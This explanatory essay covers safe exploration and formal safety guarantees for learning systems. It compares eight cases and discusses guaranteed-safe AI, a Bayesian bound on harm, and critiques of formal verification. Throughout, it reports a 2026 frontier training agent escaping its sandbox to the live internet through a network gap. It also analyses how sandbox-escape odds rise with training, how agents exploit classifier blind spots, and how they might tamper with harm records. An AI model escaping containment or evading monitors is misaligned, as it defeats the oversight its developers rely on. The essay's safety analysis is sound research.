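By December, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, had proposed common rules requiring companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models are about to cross a set capability threshold. For the first threshold, they wanted the criteria to focus on how well developers can monitor a model, because OpenAI had found that monitoring becomes harder as models improve. They suggested basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that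 perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. InfoCom reports that the proposal also left open who would enforce the thresholds.

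## What the cases share and where they differ

The table sets out what the designers knew in each of the eight cases, what they could guarantee, and what the method depended on.

| Case | Known in advance | Who stated the constraint | Guarantee | Did it hold during training? | Assumption it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor with a computed safe set | Equation of motion, bound on the disturbance | Designers, as a floor and a ceiling | Hard, within the bound | Yes, except in a test with a fan and no online check | The disturbance stays within its bound |
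| Controller tuning with SafeOpt | A safe starting controller, how smoothly performance varies | Designers, as a minimum score | Probabilistic in theory, none for the version flown | Yes, in 30 tests | Performance changes no faster than the model allows |
| Safety Gym | Nothing about the robot or the hazards | Designers, as a cost for each unsafe step | Soft, on average cost | No | Data from one policy predict the cost of the next |
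| Learning behind a safety filter | The largest safe set (in the tests, a simulator and a trained fallback policy) | Designers, as walls and pillars | Hard, for a perfect filter | Yes with the rollout filter, no with the value filter | The filter correctly predicts where an action leads |
| Atari with a human overseer | A person's judgment | A person, one action at a time | None | Yes in *Pong* and *Space Invaders*, no in *Road Runner* | The classifier recognizes danger in situations new to it |
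| Safe RLHF | Labels for harmful answers | Annotators, through a learned cost model | Soft, on average cost | Not required | The cost model is right about the answers that training favours |
| ReGuard | A simulator that registers failures | Designers, as a distance or a budget | None | No | The simulator and the inferred state include everything that matters |
| Frontier training in 2026 | The design of the sandbox | Developers, as limits on access | None | No | The agent finds no gap, or monitors catch it in time |

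Of the eight cases, only the two quadrotors and the frontier models could do real damage while they learned. In the other five, the accidents happened in a simulator or a game, or the harmful text reached hardly anyone. The quadrotors' designers knew enough to rule out most dangerous actions before the first flight. The frontier models' developers had no comparable knowledge, although their systems could do far more harm.

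### Four common parts

Most of the cases combine a definition of harm, some knowledge from before learning starts, a check on actions, and a safe fallback. A strong part can make up for a weak one. Saunders and colleagues had no model of their games, so a person had to check every action. SafeOpt cannot interrupt a test, so its prediction has to be right before the test starts. The Safety Gym algorithms don't check actions before the agent takes them and have no fallback policy, and their agents took unsafe actions throughout training.

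According to Liaw and Plaut, methods that rely on a safe fallback usually also assume that a single step can break the constraint only by a limited amount and that the fallback meets the constraint by a known margin.

Suppose the expected cost per step must not exceed 0.5, the fallback costs 0.3, and the worst possible action costs 1.5. An agent that experiments freely on one step in six and otherwise uses the fallback has an expected cost of at most:

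1/6 × 1.5 + 5/6 × 0.3 = 0.5

If the harm from the worst action is 1,000, the agent can experiment on only about one step in 5,000. If there is no limit to the harm, it cannot experiment this way at all. A fallback therefore allows free exploration only where the harm from mistakes is limited. Where harm could be irreparable, the agent needs to know which actions to avoid.

### Whether harm can be specified

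Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues point out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that engineers routinely write safety specifications for automatic controllers. The task gets harder as a system becomes more general. A rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice would require a detailed model of the world, because the harm can depend on facts far outside the conversation. A rule against advice the chatbot believes to be harmful would avoid this, but it would require a reliable way to read beliefs from a neural network.

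In the cases in the table, designers could write down constraints on a position, a score or a budget. For harmful text, they could only collect people's judgments and train a network to imitate them. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that such a proxy may become unreliable once a system optimizes against it, as the language model in Safe RLHF does with the cost model. They also require that a system be able to satisfy its specification completely, which removes the pressure to keep optimizing. The corrected cost in RePO can be completely satisfied because it stops at zero, but the original cost in Safe RLHF cannot.

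Some specifications are easier to write for a whole system than for one of its parts. Nobody can formally define correct object recognition for a self-driving car, but engineers can require that the car not hit anything. Pandya and colleagues similarly measured harm by distance and money instead of judging each sentence the agent wrote.

The difficulty of specifying rules explains less about the incidents of 2026. The September agent broke a rule against using the live internet, and that rule is almost as easy to state as a ceiling of 2.8 m. The agent broke it because the network had a gap. Specification would become difficult again if developers gave such an agent legitimate internet access, because they would have to specify which of its many possible actions were harmful.

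### Whether the environment can be modelled

The quadrotor's equation of motion left out turbulence, but the bound on the disturbance covered it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people similarly, with a set of possible behaviours instead of a single prediction. Bajcsy and Fisac also model people this way, and hope AI models trained on large amounts of human behaviour will supply narrower, more realistic sets than the pessimistic ones control engineers have traditionally used.

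Small errors in a model add up over a long run. If a policy is provably safe according to the model, and the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each of n steps, then:

P(safe in reality) ≥ (1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in a million, this guarantees a probability of about 90 percent over 100,000 steps, but only about 0.005 percent over 10 million steps, the length of a training run for the Point robot in Safety Gym. A model good enough for one flight may therefore be nearly useless for guaranteeing safety throughout training.

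Unlike turbulent air, a research cluster was built by people, and its software follows exact rules. It is hard to model because it is large and has many services that engineers can misconfigure. The effects of an agent with internet access are much harder to model, because the model would have to include other people's servers, with flaws their owners may not know about. When OpenAI resumed training without live internet access, it also reduced what a model would need to cover.

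### Disturbances and agents that learn

Fisac and colleagues calculated the safe set as if the air were an opponent, but the learner's training had no effect on the air, so a bound that held on one flight would probably hold on the next. An agent's behaviour, by contrast, changes with its reward. If an error in the check lets the agent earn more, training steers the agent towards that error. This happened in *Road Runner*, where the agent found a corner of the screen that the Blocker did not classify as dangerous.

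In control theory, a perfect safety filter prevents failure whatever actions the policy proposes, even if those actions are chosen to cause failure. This assumes that the policy can affect the machine only through actions that the filter checks. The quadrotor's learner produced only one number, the thrust. A language-model agent can write programs, and its safety filter is itself a program, possibly on a computer that the agent can reach, so the agent might be able to alter it.

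Training can therefore make a barrier less effective even if the barrier itself doesn't change. Suppose a route out of a sandbox takes 20 correct steps. An agent that gets each step right half the time has about a one-in-a-million chance of escaping on a given attempt. At 90 percent per step the chance is 12 percent, and at 99 percent it is 82 percent. A test early in training is a poor guide to the risk near the end.

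### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend the control engineers' approach to AI in general. They call a system guaranteed safe if it has a quantitative guarantee from three components: a world model, a safety specification, and a verifier that shows how far the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be a proof, an upper bound on the probability of failure, or an estimate that converges on such a bound with more computation.

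The quadrotor nearly fits this description already, with the reachability calculation as its verifier. Frontier training in 2026 had neither a validated world model nor a verifier. Attacks by automated agents would rank around the middle of the paper's eleven-level scale of verifiers, because they can find failures but give no bound on those that remain. A strong guarantee needs a verifier at one of the top three levels.

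The main argument for the proposal is that tests alone cannot give enough confidence. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users got around its safeguards within a day. A system might also recognize a test and behave differently during it. Dalrymple and colleagues note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that a better theory of civil engineering later cut the failure rate to below 0.4 percent per decade. This shows that a good theory can improve safety, but an AI system, unlike a bridge, could get better at exploiting the theory's errors.

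They also argue that a proof can be easy to check even when it is very hard to find. A program of a few hundred lines can check it, so people could let a powerful but untrusted AI system design software and prove it correct, and rely only on the checker.

*Provably Safe AI*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, describes a related result in which a neural network learned to add numbers and an automated method converted what it had learned into Python code. The researchers then used Dafny, a language for writing verified programs, to prove that the code adds any numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. The speaker calls this a toy example. Addition has an exact specification and no outside environment, so the example avoids the two difficulties that matter most for a general agent.

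One objection is that the world is too complex to model well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies:

- A model can include its own uncertainty, so a poor model leads to a weaker guarantee and not to a false one.
- An AI system dangerous enough to carry out complicated plans reliably could exist only in a world that is predictable enough to model.
- Every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a model makes them explicit.

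The reply about predictability is the least convincing. The September agent found a way out by trial and error, without an accurate model of OpenAI's network. A proof of isolation must rule out every route, so an attacker needs only one that works. The reply about explicit assumptions is more convincing. OpenAI's safety case had stated what its other runs relied on, so OpenAI could identify which of them to stop.

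A model can also represent uncertainty only about possibilities that someone has put into it. The quadrotor's bound was wide enough to cover causes the designers hadn't listed, as long as their combined effect on acceleration was small. Software has no obvious equivalent, because a single wrong setting can expose a whole network.

### A Bayesian bound on the probability of harm

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues develop a filter for when the correct world model is unknown. It considers many theories of how the world works, each of which gives a probability that a proposed action will cause harm. If one of the theories is correct, the highest of these probabilities is an upper bound on the true probability of harm. To keep far-fetched theories from setting this bound, the filter drops those that the data have made too improbable.

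Each theory starts with a prior probability, and the data change this to a posterior probability. The filter keeps a set I_α, which contains every theory whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all more probable ones. The bound is:

P(harm | true theory) ≤ max over i in I_α of P(harm | theory i)

If α is smaller than δ·p*, where p* is the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ this holds at every step and for every action.

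The proof relies on the fact that data generated by the true theory are seldom strong evidence against it. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior never falls below δ·p*. Because the posteriors add up to 1, any theory with a posterior above α is in the set. The true theory therefore stays in the set, so the highest prediction in the set is at least as high as the true theory's.

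Suppose three theories began with equal priors, and the data have led to these posteriors:

| Theory | Posterior | Predicted probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.001 |
| B | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.90 |

The posterior-weighted average prediction is about 4 percent. For 95 percent confidence, α must be below 0.05/3, or about 0.017. Theory C then stays in the set, and the bound is 90 percent. Raising α to 0.05 removes theory C and lowers the bound to 30 percent, but the confidence falls to about 85 percent.

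The bound becomes more cautious as the number of theories grows. With a million equally likely theories, α must be below one in 20 million, so almost any theory that the data have not all but ruled out can block an action. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might reduce it.

They also proved a simpler result for independent observations from a fixed distribution. Given enough observations, it is enough to check only the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted harm, which is theory B in the example. But the result does not specify how many observations are needed, and a learning agent keeps changing the distribution of its data.

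The filters were tested on a simulated slot machine with ten arms that explodes if a reward is too high. The rewards depended on a hidden list of ten zeros and ones, with 1,024 possible lists. An agent chose arms for up to 25 steps in each of 10,000 episodes. With α close to 0, the filter rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little reward. With α close to 1, the filter rejected few actions, and the agent often died. In between, the filter did about as well as one that used the average prediction, sometimes a little better and sometimes worse.

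With 1,024 equally likely possibilities, 95 percent confidence requires α to be below about 0.00005. The proof therefore applies with this confidence only at the low end of the range, where the agent achieved little. At larger values of α, the filter usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50 percent chance of causing an explosion.

The bound does not solve the problem of the two identical doors. Either could be the bad one, so the filter blocks both, and the agent never learns which is good.

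The condition on the prior, that the true theory must be among those considered, is hard to meet in frontier training. In September, the network restrictions had a gap that OpenAI had not known about. If none of the theories had included such a gap, the highest predicted risk could have been low even though the real risk was high.

Bengio and colleagues also consider an agent that tampers with the system that records harm. One theory may predict actual harm while another predicts recorded harm. Both fit the data equally well while the recording works, so both stay in the set if α is small enough. The filter can then block the first attempt at tampering, provided the theory about actual harm counts tampering as harmful. After a successful attempt, the records would favour the wrong theory, the one that predicts recorded harm. OpenAI's monitoring had a similar flaw, in that it sometimes treated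 an agent's failure to get information as a sign that the agent had not left the sandbox.

Their remaining open problems include the amount of computation required, errors in the neural networks that would have to approximate the calculation, and how to make sure that the agent has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimate. Until someone solves the last problem, the proof does not protect against a trained agent that exploits those loopholes, which turbulence cannot learn to do.

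### Objections to formal guarantees

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Verifying the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021 protected the landing against certain programming errors, but not against a faulty transistor or unexpected terrain. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for about 20 percent of the risk, so perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50 to 40 percent.

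The quadrotor case supports part of this objection, since its guarantee depended on a disturbance bound that could not be proved. The conditional guarantee was still useful, because the engineers could use it to work out what to measure in flight.

Dickson also argues that the most serious AI threats are too complex to model. Predicting whether a new virus would harm people might require simulating a human body, with about 36 trillion cells, over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. The starting data would be just as hard to obtain, since a map of a millionth of a human brain took 1.4 petabytes. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* similarly describes the biology needed for such proofs as far beyond the state of the art.

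A commenter on Dickson's essay replied that Dalrymple and colleagues propose something narrower, such as a DNA synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Such a machine could check each order against a list without having to simulate a body. The reply is fair, but a list protects only against the dangers someone has put on it. Amodei and colleagues made the same criticism of hard-coded safety rules.

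Better AI may not remove the obstacle soon. Dickson accepts that AI can help to find proofs but expects much less help with models and measurements, on which experts have already spent millions of hours. It is also hard to show that a proof describes the machine actually in use. Someone who talks to a chatbot over the internet cannot check this, and checking a physical machine would take continuous inspection. METR and Redwood were in a similar position when OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses they had found.

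Both sides accept that engineers can verify software, and the failure in frontier training was in software. Examples in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* include isolating a data centre's users from each other and replacing vulnerable software with verified versions. Dickson recommends verifying the code of powerful AI systems. Proving that a sandbox has no exit through its own software is a large task, but it does not require a model of the human body or of society. The proof would still cover only the components that engineers had included, and attackers have broken into verified systems through physical weaknesses in the hardware.

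Isolation alone is not enough, because developers train agents for use outside the sandbox. *Formal Verification is Overrated* supports building verified tools but argues that they cannot replace work on AI safety, partly because systems restricted to such tools could not compete with generally capable ones.

Even without proofs, AI developers can adopt the methods of safety engineering. Feakins and colleagues point out that AI researchers justify using safety cases by citing the approach's record in other industries, and that this record is relevant only if the researchers also adopt the methods behind it. They criticize one published AI safety case for using evidence to support the claim that a model poses no risk of new cyberattacks without explaining why that evidence is sufficient. The September incident illustrates why such an explanation matters, because evidence that known routes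 to the internet were closed did not establish that all routes were closed.

### Exploration that the agent has learned

Some alignment researchers doubt that avoiding accidents is the most important exploration problem for advanced systems. They distinguish random exploration, which the training algorithm adds, from exploration that the policy does itself. If a policy is safe and its environment can tolerate some random actions, epsilon-greedy exploration is safe on average, and making the environment tolerant is ordinary engineering. A policy that has learned to explore, however, explores to pursue whatever objective it has acquired.

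Suppose an agent trains in small mazes where a green arrow always marks the exit, and it learns to look for the arrow. In a larger maze with the arrow away from the exit, exploring will make the agent better at finding the arrow, but will not lead it to check whether its designers wanted it to reach the arrow or the exit. On this view, exploration makes the agent more capable without correcting its objective, and methods that keep it out of traps don't correct the objective either.

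One reply to the objection is that accidents and mistaken objectives are separate problems, and that preventing accidents is valuable even if it does nothing to correct a mistaken objective. The objection also fits some of the cases poorly. In Safety Gym, the training algorithm controls how the agent explores from one episode to the next, and the benchmark counts violations of the designers' own constraint throughout training.

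Another reply is that an agent uncertain about its objective would have a reason to investigate it. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a formal version, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a person and an AI system share a reward function that only the person knows, so the system can do well only by learning from the person. Such learning requires correct assumptions about how people's behaviour reveals what they want, and many methods for learning rewards are very sensitive to errors in such assumptions.

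The September 20 incident fits the objection much better than Safety Gym does. The agent explored deliberately within a single episode, and nothing it discovered was relevant to whether OpenAI wanted it to get the answer that way.

The quadrotor's filter replaced any unsafe thrust command, whether it was random or deliberate. A sandbox without gaps would also stop both kinds of exploration. But if reaching a gap takes many correct steps, random actions will almost never find it, while an agent that has learned to search may.
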